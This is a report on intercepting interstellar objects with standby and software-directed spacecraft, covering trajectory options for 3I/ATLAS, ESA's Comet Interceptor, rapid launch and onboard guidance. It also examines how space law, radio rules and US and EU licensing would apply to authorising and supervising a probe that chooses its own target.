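3I/ATLAS was discovered too late for a probe launched from Earth to reach it. New Horizons left Earth faster than any other spacecraft, but it had only about 12.5 km/s left after escaping Earth's gravity, roughly half of what 3I/ATLAS required. Yaginuma and colleagues suggest that Janus, a pair of small asteroid probes in storage, might have made the trip if launched within days of the discovery, but this is implausible given their own figure of 24 km/s for the speed required.

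Mars was a better starting point because the comet passed it on 3 October 2025. Yaginuma and colleagues think the ageing spacecraft now orbiting Mars could probably have made the manoeuvre, which seems optimistic. A burn close to the planet would use its gravity and might reduce the velocity change needed on 1 July from 3.5 to about 2.6 km/s. Even so, with an exhaust speed of 3 km/s, propellant would have to make up more than half of the craft's mass, and old orbiters have used most of theirs. Snodgrass, Galand and colleagues (2025) add in *Intercepting Interstellar Objects* that existing craft usually lack suitable instruments for a fast comet flyby.

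A bolder proposal was to send Juno, a NASA probe orbiting Jupiter, to the comet 3I/ATLAS. In *Intercepting 3I/ATLAS at its Closest Approach to Jupiter with the Juno Spacecraft*, Loeb, Hibberd and Crowl (2025) calculated that two burns in September 2025 could bring Juno to the comet on 14 March 2026. The second burn would take place close to Jupiter, where the craft moves fastest and a burn adds the most energy. Together the burns required a velocity change of 2.68 km/s. Loeb and colleagues estimate that Juno was capable of 2.74 km/s at launch with full tanks, but it had since used much of that to reach Jupiter and enter orbit. With their safety margin, the flight would have required 3.08 km/s, more than Juno had even at launch. Its main engine had also been idle since 2016.

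The study also found a lower-propellant option, in which Juno would use 110 kg to pass 27 million km from the comet, about half the comet's closest distance to Jupiter. At that range, each pixel of Juno's camera would cover roughly 18,000 km.

A spacecraft that can't reach an object may still be able to photograph it. ESA's Trace Gas Orbiter turned its camera towards 3I/ATLAS from Mars orbit on 3 October 2025, according to Sky at Night Magazine's *We can visit interstellar comets like 3I/ATLAS with spacecraft*. Even this takes preparation, because operators need to know how bright the object will be. Nobody could see the comet from Earth from 8 to 30 October. *Tracking the Activity of the Interstellar Object 3I/ATLAS through its Perihelion* (2025) describes how astronomers followed its brightness then, using spacecraft that observe the Sun's surroundings.

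### Releasing a waiting craft: Comet Interceptor

Comet Interceptor should avoid most of these problems, because it will already be in space with full tanks and suitable instruments when its comet comes within reach. *The European Space Agency's Comet Interceptor lies in wait* explains that the spacecraft's designers therefore had to allow for a wide range of comets and flyby directions.

ESA has capped its share of the cost at €150 million, and construction is well advanced. Clubic reported that in May 2026 a French institute delivered its finished electron detector for testing. The satellite builder Sener has received the first scientific flight hardware, according to 5min.at's *Grazer Messgerät für ESA-Weltraummission übergeben*.

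ESA originally planned to launch Comet Interceptor in late 2029 with a space telescope called Ariel, but now plans to launch it in late 2028 or early 2029. Ariel fell behind schedule, which allowed an earlier and more capable launch, as Foust reported in *ESA’s Comet Interceptor mission moves up launch* (2026). The preferred option is now an Ariane 64 rocket that will also carry a commercial communications satellite. The change lets the craft carry more propellant, which raises its delta-v from about 600 to 1,000 m/s, according to Universe Magazine's *Comet Interceptor mission will be launched ahead of schedule*.

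The craft will wait in a large orbit around L2 that takes about six months to complete. *The Comet Interceptor Mission* (Jones, Snodgrass and colleagues, 2024) explains that this orbit is unstable, so controllers will have to correct it every 28 days, though the corrections add up to only 2.3 m/s a year. The instability also makes the orbit easy to leave. A small push at the right moment can send the craft away from the Earth, or back past the Moon, whose gravity can throw it out of the Earth's neighbourhood at 1 to 1.4 km/s. *Considerations on the process of target selection for the Comet Interceptor mission* (Snodgrass, Mazzotta Epifani and colleagues, 2025) estimates that, with good timing, enough propellant for a 600 m/s change in speed should have the effect of a change of about 1.5 km/s.

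Jones and colleagues simulated many possible missions to estimate the chance of finding a comet. They assumed that 14 new long-period comets a year would come within 2 au of the Sun, and allowed six years from launch to the end of the mission. With 600 m/s of delta-v (the change in speed it can make), the craft had an 80% chance of at least one reachable comet (30% for exactly one and 50% for several). Without the option of flying past the Moon, that chance fell to 63%. The median wait was one to two years. Universe Magazine reported that increasing the delta-v to 1,000 m/s should reduce the chance of finding no suitable comet from about 20% to less than 10%.

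If no suitable comet appears, the craft will visit a short-period comet with a well-known orbit. The earliest launch among the backups that Jones and colleagues listed is in March 2029, so a launch in 2028 would need a new calculation.

### Three craft at the comet

Shortly before the flyby, Comet Interceptor will release two probes of about 35 kg each. The Japanese space agency is supplying the first, B1, and ESA the second, B2. Neither has an engine, so the main craft has to aim itself at each probe's target point before releasing the probe.

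| Hours before closest approach | Action |
|---|---|
| 44 | Final aim at a point 850 km from the comet |
| 42 | Release of B1 |
| 30 | Change of course to pass at 400 km |
| 24 | Release of B2 |
| 20 | Main craft moves out to 1,000 km |

The last manoeuvre changes the main craft's speed by 8.5 m/s. Multiplying that change by 20 hours gives an estimated shift of 612 km, close to the 600 km required.

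The three craft will measure the gas, dust and magnetic field along different paths. When a single craft records a change, scientists often can't tell whether conditions differ from place to place or have changed over time. Simultaneous measurements help them tell which. The probes will send their data to the main craft, which will pass them on to Earth over the following months.

### Choosing the comet

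The craft can meet a comet only between 0.9 and 1.2 au from the Sun, close to the plane of Earth's orbit and at 10 to 70 km/s. The comet should also give off no more dust than Halley's Comet.

Snodgrass and colleagues tested ways of choosing a target on 132 past comets. In the first method, they put science ahead of feasibility. They kept bright comets that seemed to be on an early visit to the inner Solar System, orbited in the same direction as the planets and would meet the craft before passing closest to the Sun. Nine remained, but of the five whose trajectories the team had calculated, only C/2003 T4 was reachable. In the second method, they first removed every comet that was out of reach or had no calculated trajectory, and then applied scientific criteria. Three comets remained, none of which had survived the first method.

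| Comet | Distance from the Sun at discovery | Distance at the latest departure date | Flyby speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| C/2001 Q4 (NEAT) | 10.1 au | 4.2 au | 57 km/s |
| C/2003 T4 (LINEAR) | 6.5 au | 6.3 au | 55 km/s |
| C/2008 A1 (McNaught) | 3.7 au | 7.9 au | 46 km/s |
| C/2013 US10 (Catalina) | 8.3 au | 8.7 au | 76 km/s |

Astronomers discovered comets C/2008 A1 and C/2013 US10 after the craft would have had to leave, and C/2003 T4 just weeks before. Only C/2001 Q4 allowed time for a considered choice, because they discovered it almost two years before the deadline. Based on a simple extrapolation of the comets' brightness, the Rubin Observatory would have detected all four at least a year before the deadline.

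The first method had rejected C/2001 Q4 because it orbited in the opposite direction to the planets, which usually means a fast flyby. But its orbit was so steeply tilted that the flyby speed would have been well within the limit. Software that applied the same filters would also have rejected what was probably the best target. Calculating the flyby speed of every reachable comet would work better.

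People will choose the actual target, considering each comet individually. The mission's scientists are working out which properties matter most, and ESA will analyse trajectories in detail before the final selection. Jones and colleagues expect this work to begin at least six months before departure. The choice will depend mainly on orbits, because most comets will still be too far from the Sun for anyone to measure how much water vapour they give off.

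If Rubin finds few comets beyond 10 au, the mission will probably have to take the first suitable one. If Rubin finds many, ESA could use a grading system such as the one in *A Potential Aid in the Target Selection for the Comet Interceptor Mission* (2023), which accounts for the time remaining, much like the rule for waiting described earlier.

### Reaching an interstellar object

Comet Interceptor is unlikely to visit an interstellar object. *The visibility of the Ōtautahi-Oxford interstellar object population model in LSST* estimates that at most 0.95% of those Rubin discovers will come close enough to the Sun. If Rubin finds ten in ten years, the expected number that come within this range during a five-year wait is about 0.05. One discovery every four months would raise that number only to 0.14. The chance of a visit is lower than these figures suggest, because the object must also cross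 the plane of the Earth's orbit in the right place and leave enough time for the journey, which ESA expects to take from six months to three years.

In their paper on interstellar objects, Snodgrass and colleagues propose building a more capable version, using specifications from a study led by Alan Stern of the Southwest Research Institute (SwRI) in Texas.

| | Comet Interceptor | Craft for interstellar objects |
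|---|---|---|
| Delta-v | 0.6 km/s, or about 1 km/s with the new launch | 3 km/s |
| Greatest distance from the Sun at the flyby | 1.2 au | 3 au |
| Fastest flyby | 70 km/s | 100 km/s |
| Length of mission | 6 years | 10 years |

Delta-v is the hardest of these to increase. With an exhaust speed of 3 km/s, propellant would make up 63% of the larger craft's mass at departure, compared with 28% for a craft that needs 1 km/s. The larger craft would also need its own rocket. Snodgrass and colleagues want it to carry a mass spectrometer to identify the object's gases, although Stern's team treated the spectrometer as optional. Snodgrass's team also thinks astronomers must first use Rubin to find out how common interstellar objects are, because otherwise nobody can estimate how long the craft would have to wait.

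SwRI (2025) says its proposed spacecraft could have intercepted 3I/ATLAS. That is hard to reconcile with the 24 km/s that Yaginuma and colleagues calculated for leaving Earth on the day of discovery, so SwRI presumably assumes an earlier warning. Snodgrass and colleagues conclude that Comet Interceptor could not have reached the comet even if it had been discovered much earlier. 3I/ATLAS was far from the Earth when it passed closest to the Sun, and the routes that needed the least fuel would have led to flybys at about 80 km/s.

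Other researchers have designed missions to chase interstellar objects after they have left the inner Solar System. Snodgrass and colleagues consider these missions impractical because their designers don't explain how a craft would find a faint target, or communicate with Earth, from 100 au or more away.

### Launching from the ground

A probe could also wait on Earth, where engineers can maintain it and fit new instruments. Moore and colleagues proposed this in 2021, with a rocket to launch the probe straight towards its target. Stern's team rejected the idea. They calculated that such a probe would have to launch within 30 days of the object's discovery to do better than one waiting in space, and judged this unrealistic for an interplanetary craft.

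The US Space Force showed in its Victus Nox exercise that a smaller satellite can launch much faster. Millennium Space Systems supplied the satellite and Firefly Aerospace supplied the rocket. Both companies kept teams on standby without knowing when the order would come, and the rocket took off on 14 September 2023.

| Stage | Time | Main constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Building and preparing the satellite and rocket | About a year | Hardware |
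| Moving the satellite to the launch site, testing and fuelling it, and fitting it to its adapter | 58 hours | People handling hardware |
| Calculating the trajectory, enclosing the satellite, mounting it on the rocket and making final preparations | 24 hours | People handling hardware |
| Waiting for the launch window | 3 hours | Orbital timing |
| Making the satellite ready for work in orbit | 37 hours | Checks by people and software |

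Faster decisions would have saved very little time, because people spent most of the hours moving, fuelling and testing equipment. Software could speed up the trajectory calculation and some of the checks, but it could not shorten the wait for the launch window, which opens when the Earth's rotation lines the launch site up with the intended orbit.

The stages after the initial build add up to about five days, well within Stern's limit. But Victus Nox went into low Earth orbit, which needs much less energy than a flight to a comet, and the companies had to stay ready for only a limited period. An interstellar probe might need crews on standby for years. Comet Interceptor's managers also expected difficulty keeping their teams together with little to do during three years of storage. An interstellar probe's operator would also have to reserve a rocket and obtain a launch licence.

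Later exercises add harder tasks. In April 2024 the Space Force hired Rocket Lab and True Anomaly for Victus Haze, in which spacecraft from the two companies have to approach and inspect each other after a launch at short notice. That October it ordered two more demonstrations from Impulse Space, using craft that can change orbit quickly. These skills are useful for a standby probe, but an operator close to Earth can try an approach again, while a comet passes only once.

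### Automated flight termination

Computers already decide whether to destroy a rocket that has gone off course during launch. Traditionally, a safety officer watches radar and telemetry and can send a radio command to end the flight. An automated system on board the rocket instead uses satellite navigation and motion sensors to calculate where the rocket would fall if its engines stopped at that moment. If that point crosses a boundary that engineers set before launch, the computer shuts down the engines or fires explosive charges.

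SpaceX began relying on such a system in 2017 and Rocket Lab in 2019. On Rocket Lab's first Electron flight, in May 2017, safety officers destroyed a healthy rocket because a contractor's ground equipment had stopped relaying its position. Onboard software doesn't need that link, which is a good reason to use it, but it still depends on working hardware. On the first full flight of SpaceX's Starship, in April 2023, the system issued the destruct command, but the rocket tumbled for about 40 seconds before breaking up.

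Strictly speaking, these systems are automated, though engineers usually call them autonomous. They reduce the number of people needed during a launch but don't let software decide whether to launch.

### Steering through a fast encounter

Comet Interceptor's controllers need 12 hours to receive a navigation image, calculate a manoeuvre and send the commands. At 70 km/s, the craft covers 3 million km in that time. This delay is acceptable for a comet that telescopes have tracked for years, but an interstellar object's position may be much less certain. As with DART, later corrections must also be larger. Shifting the craft's position at the encounter by 1,000 km takes a velocity change of 23 m/s with 12 hours left and 278 m/s with one hour left.

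An interstellar object might also approach at ten times the speed at which DART hit its asteroid. Yaginuma and colleagues cite studies suggesting that flybys above 60 km/s will need onboard image processing and guidance by neural networks.

One such method is Neural-Rendezvous, which Hiroyasu Tsukamoto, Soon-Jo Chung and colleagues developed at Caltech and JPL. They started with an optimiser that repeatedly recalculates the best manoeuvre as the craft gets closer. This takes a lot of computing, so they trained a neural network to imitate the optimiser's output and produce a command almost immediately. A second controller then makes the smallest adjustment to that command that keeps the craft converging on its intended path.

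The team proved a limit on the expected miss distance that holds with high probability. The proof assumes that the navigation system's errors stay within certain bounds, so it doesn't guarantee success if the camera follows a bright jet of dust instead of the comet's solid core. The method stayed within this limit in simulated encounters with 100 possible interstellar objects. The team also tried it on a laboratory spacecraft simulator and on groups of up to 20 drones.

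Even an accurately aimed craft has to keep its camera on the target. A comet passing at 70 km/s and a distance of 1,000 km moves across the craft's sky at about 4 degrees per second. Comet Interceptor's main camera will follow its target with a rotating mirror, so the craft can keep its dust shield facing forward.

### What a machine dispatcher would need

Engineers have built or tested most of the necessary parts, though often for easier missions. The largest physical gap is the lack of a standby craft with enough delta-v to reach a typical interstellar object.

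| Requirement | What exists |
|---|---|
| Early discovery of targets | Rubin is operating, but it will find many interstellar objects less than a year before they pass the Sun, or only afterwards |
| Software to search for trajectories | In routine use on the ground |
| A standby craft for comets | Comet Interceptor, under construction |
| A standby craft for interstellar objects | Paper designs with a delta-v of about 3 km/s |
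| Up-to-date figures for propellant and the condition of the craft | Operators have them, but often don't publish them |
| A command link that software can use to order a departure | Technically possible, but no known mission gives software this authority |
| A rocket and crew on permanent standby | Demonstrated for a small satellite in low Earth orbit, for a limited period |
| Automated flight termination | In routine use |
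| Onboard guidance for a fast encounter | Flown at 6.1 km/s on DART; tested in simulation and on laboratory craft and drones for interstellar objects |
| Instruments for an unfamiliar object | Under construction for Comet Interceptor; only proposed for a dedicated interstellar mission |

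## Authorisation and supervision under space law

A government must approve a private space mission before launch and supervise it afterwards, whether a person or an AI chooses the target. This duty comes from the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which all the major spacefaring countries have joined. The treaty predates plans to let software direct a probe, but three of its articles limit what a State may allow such a probe to do.

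### What the treaty requires

Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty makes States responsible for their national activities in space, whether a government agency or a company carries them out. Private activities also need "authorization and continuing supervision by the appropriate State Party" (text as published by the US Federal Aviation Administration). The treaty doesn't define supervision, but the word "continuing" implies that a single approval before launch is not enough. The State has to supervise the people running the mission as well as the craft.

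The rule on authorisation covers only private missions. A NASA mission is an act of the State itself, while ESA and its member States share responsibility for ESA missions. The "appropriate" State to authorise a company's mission is usually the one where the company is based, sometimes together with the one it launches from. For example, Rocket Lab needs approval from both the United States and New Zealand to launch from New Zealand.

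Under Article VIII, a State keeps jurisdiction and control over its space objects wherever they are, according to Orbital Radar's *Space Policy & Regulation*. That State is the one that has entered the object in its registry. "Control" here makes most sense as a legal right to direct the object, because a State keeps its rights over a satellite even if the satellite's radio fails.

Article IX requires States to act with due regard to the interests of other States. A State must also consult the others before going ahead if it has reason to believe a planned activity could cause harmful interference. Suppose an American probe is about to fire a projectile into a comet that a Japanese probe will photograph a day later. The dust could ruin the pictures or damage the Japanese craft, so the United States would have to consult Japan first. If software chose the comet and sent the probe within the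 hour, nobody in the American government would have had time to notice the problem. Article IX is also the basis for the rules against contaminating other worlds.

States discuss how to apply the treaty in the UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, which has more than 100 members and decides by consensus. As of late 2026, the committee is not known to have adopted any rule or guideline on AI in spacecraft. Its most relevant work is a set of 21 voluntary guidelines from 2019 on keeping space usable in the long term. One of them advises governments to ensure operators have suitable procedures and the means to comply with the rules. National regulators therefore have to decide how the treaty applies to a probe that makes its own choices.

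### The permissions one American probe would need

If a company in California built an interceptor to wait in space until its software found an interstellar object worth visiting, the company would deal with at least two regulators, and possibly four.

The company launching the rocket needs a licence from the FAA. The agency's space office has to protect public health and safety, property, national security and foreign policy, according to the House Science Committee's *A Review of the Office of Space Commerce's Mission Authorization Proposal*. The office had licensed 1,180 launches and re-entries by July 2026, including 145 launches that year. Several agencies review the payload as part of the licensing process. They could ask how the probe will behave, but the FAA does not license activities between launch and re-entry.

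The probe also needs a radio licence from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). On 22 July 2026 the FCC adopted new satellite rules, Part 100, to replace Part 25, according to DLA Piper's *FCC overhauls space and satellite licensing process* (2026). Under the draft order, the FCC's *Space Modernization for the 21st Century* (2026), the commission presumes that an application is in the public interest if it meets a list of fixed criteria, and staff concentrate on whatever falls outside them. The draft also extended most licences to 20 years, which would suit a probe that may have to wait a long time for its target.

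Part 100 adds a licence category for "variable trajectory" space stations (Holland & Knight, 2026). The FCC's draft mentioned craft that carry satellites between orbits, some servicing craft and commercial lunar spacecraft as likely users. An interceptor that leaves its waiting orbit to chase a comet seems to fit the category too.

AstroForge had no such category for its asteroid probe Odin. The FCC licensed Odin in its experimental category, and some questions on the application did not apply, according to Payload. One concerned orbital debris, but the probe's nearest and farthest points from the Earth were "infinity by definition", according to the company's chief executive. The licence, issued on 18 October 2024, covered both commands sent to Odin and data sent back, according to *Asteroid-mining company AstroForge gets 1st-ever FCC license for commercial deep-space mission*.

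The FCC is unlikely to consider whether software should choose a mission's target. In July 2026 it licensed a Reflect Orbital satellite that will reflect sunlight onto the ground at night. Nearly 1,900 people and organisations commented, and most opposed the mission, often because it could harm astronomy and wildlife. According to The Space Review's *Getting to yes—or no*, the commission replied that such effects were outside its authority because it was approving only the use of radio frequencies. The choice of a comet has at least as little to do with radio frequencies, so the commission would probably treat it the same way.

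### Nuclear material

A probe that travels far from the Sun may need nuclear material to generate electricity or keep its instruments warm. A presidential memorandum of August 2019, NSPM-20, divided launches carrying such material into three tiers by risk. The first tier covers radioactive material up to 100,000 times a reference amount that the International Atomic Energy Agency sets for each substance. For plutonium-238, the usual fuel, the limit is about 160 grams. About 80 of NASA's small heater capsules would stay below that limit, but a single generator like the one on the Perseverance rover contains more than 20 times as much.

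The second tier covers larger amounts and reactors that run on low-enriched uranium. The third covers reactors that run on highly enriched uranium, and launches with at least a one-in-a-million chance of an accident that would expose a member of the public to more than 25 rem of radiation, about 40 times what an average American receives in a year. For government launches, the head of the responsible agency decides in the first two tiers and the White House decides in the third. The Secretary of Transportation decides for commercial launches.

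Many interceptors could skip this step because they could run on solar power. The craft proposed for interstellar objects would meet them within 3 au of the Sun, and NASA's Juno runs on solar panels at more than 5 au.

### A voluntary certificate for new kinds of mission

Neither the FAA nor the FCC examines everything a probe does in space, which leaves a gap in US supervision. The Office of Space Commerce has proposed to fill this gap with a Space Commerce Certification, and its *Department of Commerce Proposal Responding to Executive Order 14335 Section 5* (2026) sets out how the certification would work.

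The company would describe the craft and its operations, including where and when they would take place and when they would end, and name the US nationals responsible. Other agencies would then have 30 days to object, with up to two 30-day extensions. The Secretary of Commerce or a delegate would decide within 120 days, or 180 if agencies disagreed. If the Secretary and the head of another department couldn't settle a dispute, it would go to the President.

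The Secretary could refuse only if the company was unlikely to keep its commitments, or if the mission was likely to harm national security, safety, or foreign relations and international obligations. An agency that objected would have to show that the risk was specific and compelling, and that no less restrictive measure would deal with it. It would have to identify something the software might do, such as steering close to another country's satellite, rather than raise a general worry about letting software choose targets.

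The Space Review reports that the application would succeed automatically if the office did nothing for 120 days. The proposal itself is less clear, because it contains a presumption of approval but still has the Secretary issue the certificate and sets no consequence for a missed deadline.

The scheme is still at an early stage. On 20 August 2026, the Office of Space Commerce invited companies to join a pilot, according to K&L Gates' *Office of Space Commerce Opens Pilot for Novel Space Mission Authorizations* (2026). It chose four participants in November and published a first application form for comment, according to its *Space Commerce Certification* page. The pilot is non-binding, as Greenberg Traurig's *Office of Space Commerce Launches Mission Authorization Pilot Program* notes. The office's director, Taylor Jordan, told Congress that it would start with mature technologies close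 to the Earth, so a self-directed interceptor is unlikely to be an early candidate.

Companies can also ignore the scheme, because the office has no legal power to make it compulsory. Jordan said Congress could change that. *Department of Commerce Takes Step Towards Mission Authorization* concludes that the certificate "does not appear to be a complete solution".

| Permission | Who decides | What the decision does not cover |
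|---|---|---|
| Launch licence | The Secretary of Transportation, through the FAA | What the probe does after the launch |
| Radio licence | The FCC's commissioners or staff | The purpose of the mission |
| Commercial launch with nuclear material | The Secretary of Transportation | The merits of the target |
| Space Commerce Certification | The Secretary of Commerce or a delegate | Missions whose owners don't apply |

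A person therefore has to make a decision at each of these steps, although the law names an office rather than an individual. All of these decisions can come before the launch, and none of the rules requires anyone to approve the target once the probe is in space. The FCC's order does require operators to name a contact for avoiding collisions and to report any change within ten days. NASA and several companies had wanted someone to be available at all hours.

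### The proposed EU Space Act

In Europe, a company's obligations vary by country. The European Commission counted 12 national regimes when it proposed a common law, the EU Space Act, in June 2025. The law would also bind foreign companies that operate in the European market, according to Ta Nea's *Με στόχο την ώθηση του κλάδου η νέα διαστημική νομοθεσία της ΕΕ* (2025). Unlike the American certificate, the EU law would be compulsory.

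The EU Space Act is not yet law. On 19 November 2026 the European Parliament's industry committee approved its version by 72 votes to one, with two abstentions. *MEPs back EU 'Space Act' as orbital congestion doubles in three years*, in The Brussels Times, reported that the committee also backed opening negotiations with the member States.

The committee wants some applications to count as approved if the authority misses its deadline, according to WH Partners' *One Small Step For The EU Space Act* (2026). Such an approval would probably still be an act of the State, because legislators would have decided in advance that a missed deadline counts as approval. But no official would have assessed the particular mission, so if a probe makes its own decisions, nobody would have examined its software or the targets it might choose. Article VI would still require the State to supervise the mission.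 The committee allows exceptions, and a mission of this kind would be a good candidate for one.

Foreign companies could enter the market if the EU recognised their home country's rules as equivalent. The committee would limit this recognition to four years, extendable once by a year, and would require the home country to open its own market in return. A standby probe designed to last ten years could therefore outlive the recognition it was launched under.

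### Must a State be able to intervene?

A craft that accepts no commands raises a harder question than missing paperwork. The case against allowing one can be put as a short argument:

1. A State must continuously supervise the private missions it authorises, and supervision requires the power to intervene.
2. Nobody can intervene in the flight of a craft that has no command receiver.
3. Therefore, no State may lawfully authorise such a craft.

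No international court has ruled on what continuing supervision requires, so the argument has to be tested against the treaty's wording and what States have done.

Thousands of dead satellites orbit the Earth. Nobody can command them, and some have caused trouble. In April 2010 the communications satellite Galaxy 15 stopped responding to its owner, Intelsat, but kept transmitting as it drifted past other satellites. Intelsat regained control only in December, after the battery ran down and the satellite reset itself. Regulators accept that such failures happen. The FCC's new rules, for example, give operators of satellites in low orbit five years after the mission to dispose of them, "barring catastrophic failure".

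These cases show that a State can lose the power to intervene in a mission without breaking the treaty. But Intelsat had built Galaxy 15 to take commands and lost control by accident, so the cases don't show that a State may authorise a mission in which it lacks that power from the start.

Objects that never had a receiver are a better test. In January 2018 Rocket Lab launched the Humanity Star, a reflective sphere about a metre wide with no radio or engine. Two weeks later SpaceX sent a car towards the orbit of Mars on a test flight licensed by the FAA. No government could have changed the course of either object once it had been released, yet governments allowed both launches. (Sputnik 1 and Huygens also flew without command receivers, but they were not private missions, so the rule on authorisation would not have applied to them.)

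The first premise is therefore too broad. But neither the sphere nor the car could choose where to go. Regulators could roughly predict before launch how gravity and the thin upper air would move the sphere, and it fell back into the atmosphere after two months, so they had little left to supervise. If a craft's software could decide when to fire its engine, regulators would have to approve the mission without being able to calculate where the craft would go.

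A regulator can approve a craft's plan in advance, which works well if the craft is automated. An autonomous craft has no fixed list of actions to approve, but the regulator could still approve limits on its behaviour. The regulator might require the craft to stay between two altitudes, use no more than a certain amount of propellant and shut down after six months. The automated systems that destroy a rocket when it strays off course work within limits of this kind.

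Such limits are useful only if the craft stays within them. A separate, simple device that cuts off the engine at a fixed limit is much easier to trust than a promise that the main software will stay within it. The treaty's wording also presents a difficulty, because if checking the plan before launch counted as supervision, the requirement that supervision be "continuing" would add nothing to the requirement of authorisation.

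The State could instead supervise the company. Article VI supports this because it refers to activities. Companies are also much easier to supervise than distant machines. The government can demand reports, fine the company, or refuse its next licence. The proposed American certificate would rely on this approach, requiring periodic statements from the company and only limited reporting unless a problem arose.

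A government usually controls a company's activities by giving it orders. If the craft has no receiver, the company can't carry out an order to change course. Revocation, the worst penalty in the certificate scheme, would not affect a craft that was already flying. The government could still learn what the craft was doing and discourage the company from doing it again, but that would supervise the company's future missions more than its present one. Flying a craft without a receiver would also be hard to reconcile with the UN committee's advice that operators should have the means to comply.

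The second premise is closer to the truth. In Earth orbit, another spacecraft might be able to reach and capture the craft. Northrop Grumman's subsidiary SpaceLogistics has docked with commercial satellites to extend their lives, but it had the owners' cooperation. Such a mission also takes a long time to arrange, and nobody could mount one to a probe on its way to a comet.

A receiver doesn't guarantee that anyone can intervene, as the loss of Odin showed. A probe near Neptune that started a dangerous manoeuvre would continue for at least eight hours before an order to stop could arrive.

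The argument does not establish a general ban, but a narrower version is more convincing. Under it, a State should authorise a craft that can choose its own manoeuvres only if the State can stop any manoeuvre that might harm others or rule it out in advance with reliable limits. A craft without a receiver could meet that standard on a short flight in an empty orbit. Meeting it on a flight of several years would be much harder, because the other traffic, the rules and the craft's condition could all change after the limits were set.

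### The duty to switch off a transmitter

Radio law is more specific than the Outer Space Treaty. No. 22.1 of the Radio Regulations of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), which bind its member States, requires every space station to have a device for "immediate cessation" of its radio emissions "by telecommand" whenever the regulations call for it (ITU, *Space services*). A "space station" here means any radio station in space, including the transmitter on a small probe.

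A craft with no command receiver can't meet the requirement to stop transmitting immediately by telecommand. A timer will eventually silence the transmitter, but if a craft with a six-month timer starts to interfere with a weather satellite on its third day, the interference could go on for almost six months.

Satellite designers have not always complied. In January 2003, the ITU reminded operators of the rule in its circular *Cessation of emissions* because the required device might not be standard in some satellite designs. It added that, without the device, operators could not reduce potential interference by temporarily switching off the transmitter.

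The American rule was looser. Section 25.207 of the FCC's old rules required satellites to be able to stop transmitting, but it accepted battery life and timing devices as well as ground command, as FindLaw's *Cessation of emissions* shows. CustomsMobile's *Cessation of emissions* shows the same wording in January 2026. A craft with no receiver could therefore satisfy this rule but not the international one. The FCC has since adopted Part 100 to replace these rules, so a mission in 2027 will probably depend on the new wording.

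In the United States, amateur satellites must be able to stop transmitting by telecommand when the FCC orders it, under the rule in eCFR's *Space station*. A student satellite therefore had to meet a stricter standard on this point than a commercial asteroid probe.

A State might try to rely on No. 4.4 of the Radio Regulations, an exception that lets it assign frequencies outside the normal rules if the station causes no harmful interference. This exception probably does not cover a station that lacks required equipment. Even if it does, the State would be promising that the station will not interfere while having no means of stopping any interference that occurs.

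The company could comply with No. 22.1 without giving up much autonomy. The receiver could accept a single command, "stop transmitting", and ignore everything else, leaving every other decision to the mission's software. IARU (2019), the international union of radio amateurs, recommends that the shut-off system work independently of all other onboard systems.

Such a switch would silence the transmitter but leave the engine and the software running, so it would not make the craft safe. People on the ground would also lose their best source of information about what the craft was doing. A second command to shut down the engine would do far more for supervision under Article VI.

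### What this means for Autonomy-1

AstroForge plans to fly Autonomy-1 without sending it commands. The craft's legal position depends largely on whether it will have a working receiver anyway.

| Rule | With a receiver | Without a receiver |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing supervision (Article VI) | The company can obey an order to intervene | The government can set limits beforehand, watch, and penalise the company afterwards |
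| Stopping transmissions by telecommand (ITU No. 22.1) | Met, if the receiver can switch off the transmitter | Not met |
| Old US rule on stopping transmissions (25.207) | Met | Met, with a suitable timer or battery |
| Response to collision warnings (FCC, Part 100) | The company can pass on the warning or order a manoeuvre | The craft has to detect the danger itself |

The last rule could force AstroForge to break its promise. Under Part 100, operators of satellites outside geostationary orbit must take "all possible steps" to assess and reduce the risk when they receive a collision warning. If the craft had a receiver and its software failed to react, sending a command would be a possible step. Without a receiver, the company could do little and might argue that it had complied by doing nothing. A regulator that accepted this argument would reward the company for leaving out the receiver.

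A craft that plans its own manoeuvres is also harder for the operators of nearby satellites to avoid. The FCC will require operators to share predictions of where their satellites will be, and will at first encourage those in low orbit to update them every eight hours. If a satellite in low orbit changes its speed by 1 m/s along its path, it will be about 86 km from its predicted position eight hours later. Autonomy-1 could reduce this problem by transmitting each planned manoeuvre well before carrying it out. The company could then share an updated prediction without sending the craft anything.

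No regulator is known to have commented publicly on AstroForge's plan to send no commands. The simplest solution would be to fit a receiver and use it only if something went wrong. AstroForge could still show that its software can run a whole mission, and the government would have a way to intervene.

### One licence for targets nobody has found

A standby probe raises a different problem, because its owners need permission before they know where it will go. If they applied only after choosing a target, the review could take too long. Rubin will typically give 60 to 360 days' warning of an incoming interstellar object, so a 120-day review would take up a third of the longest warning period and last twice as long as the shortest. If the review for a mission to 3I/ATLAS had started on the day the comet was discovered, 1 July 2025, it would have ended on 29 October, almost four weeks after the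 comet passed Mars.

Regulators already approve some satellite movements in advance. Part 100 of the FCC's rules lets a licensed operator use its command frequencies while moving a satellite between authorised orbits, or rearranging satellites within an authorised constellation, without seeking approval each time. The operator chooses among positions the FCC has already approved.

The proposed American certificate could work similarly, though the proposal doesn't cover unknown targets. Several spacecraft could share one certificate if the company could anticipate their activities when it applied. The company would also have to state when and where the operations would take place, and report any material change later. "A flyby of one comet, between 0.9 and 1.2 au from the Sun, before 2035" would arguably be specific enough, but "a visit to whichever target the software ranks highest" would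 not, because the government would know almost nothing about what it was approving.

A licence should also define permitted targets by properties that anyone can measure, such as distance, speed and type of orbit. If a licence instead allowed visits only to objects at Level 4 or higher on the Loeb scale, the software that calculated the level would determine what the licence permitted, which is the government's job, because 3I/ATLAS can be rated anywhere from Level 1 to Level 4.

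Even a well-drafted licence could not settle every question in advance, because the government can't consult other States about interference with their missions until it knows which object the probe will visit and who else is going there. The government could require the company to announce the target some days before departure, and keep the right to object during that time. Ten days would be a small part of even a 60-day warning. A person would still not have to choose the target, but an official would have to be ready to reject it, and the probe would need a receiver so that it could be ordered not to depart.

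## Who answers when a machine's choice causes harm

If a probe's software chooses a course that causes damage, a government may have to pay compensation even though no person chose that course. Lawyers call this duty liability, and a State can be liable for an accident in which nobody did anything wrong. State responsibility, by contrast, arises when a State breaches an international obligation, even if the breach causes no damage. Moral responsibility concerns who deserves blame.

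| | What a claimant or critic must show | Who answers | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability | Damage, its cause and sometimes fault | The launching State | Compensation |
| State responsibility | Breach of an international obligation | The State whose act it was | A duty to end the breach and repair its effects |
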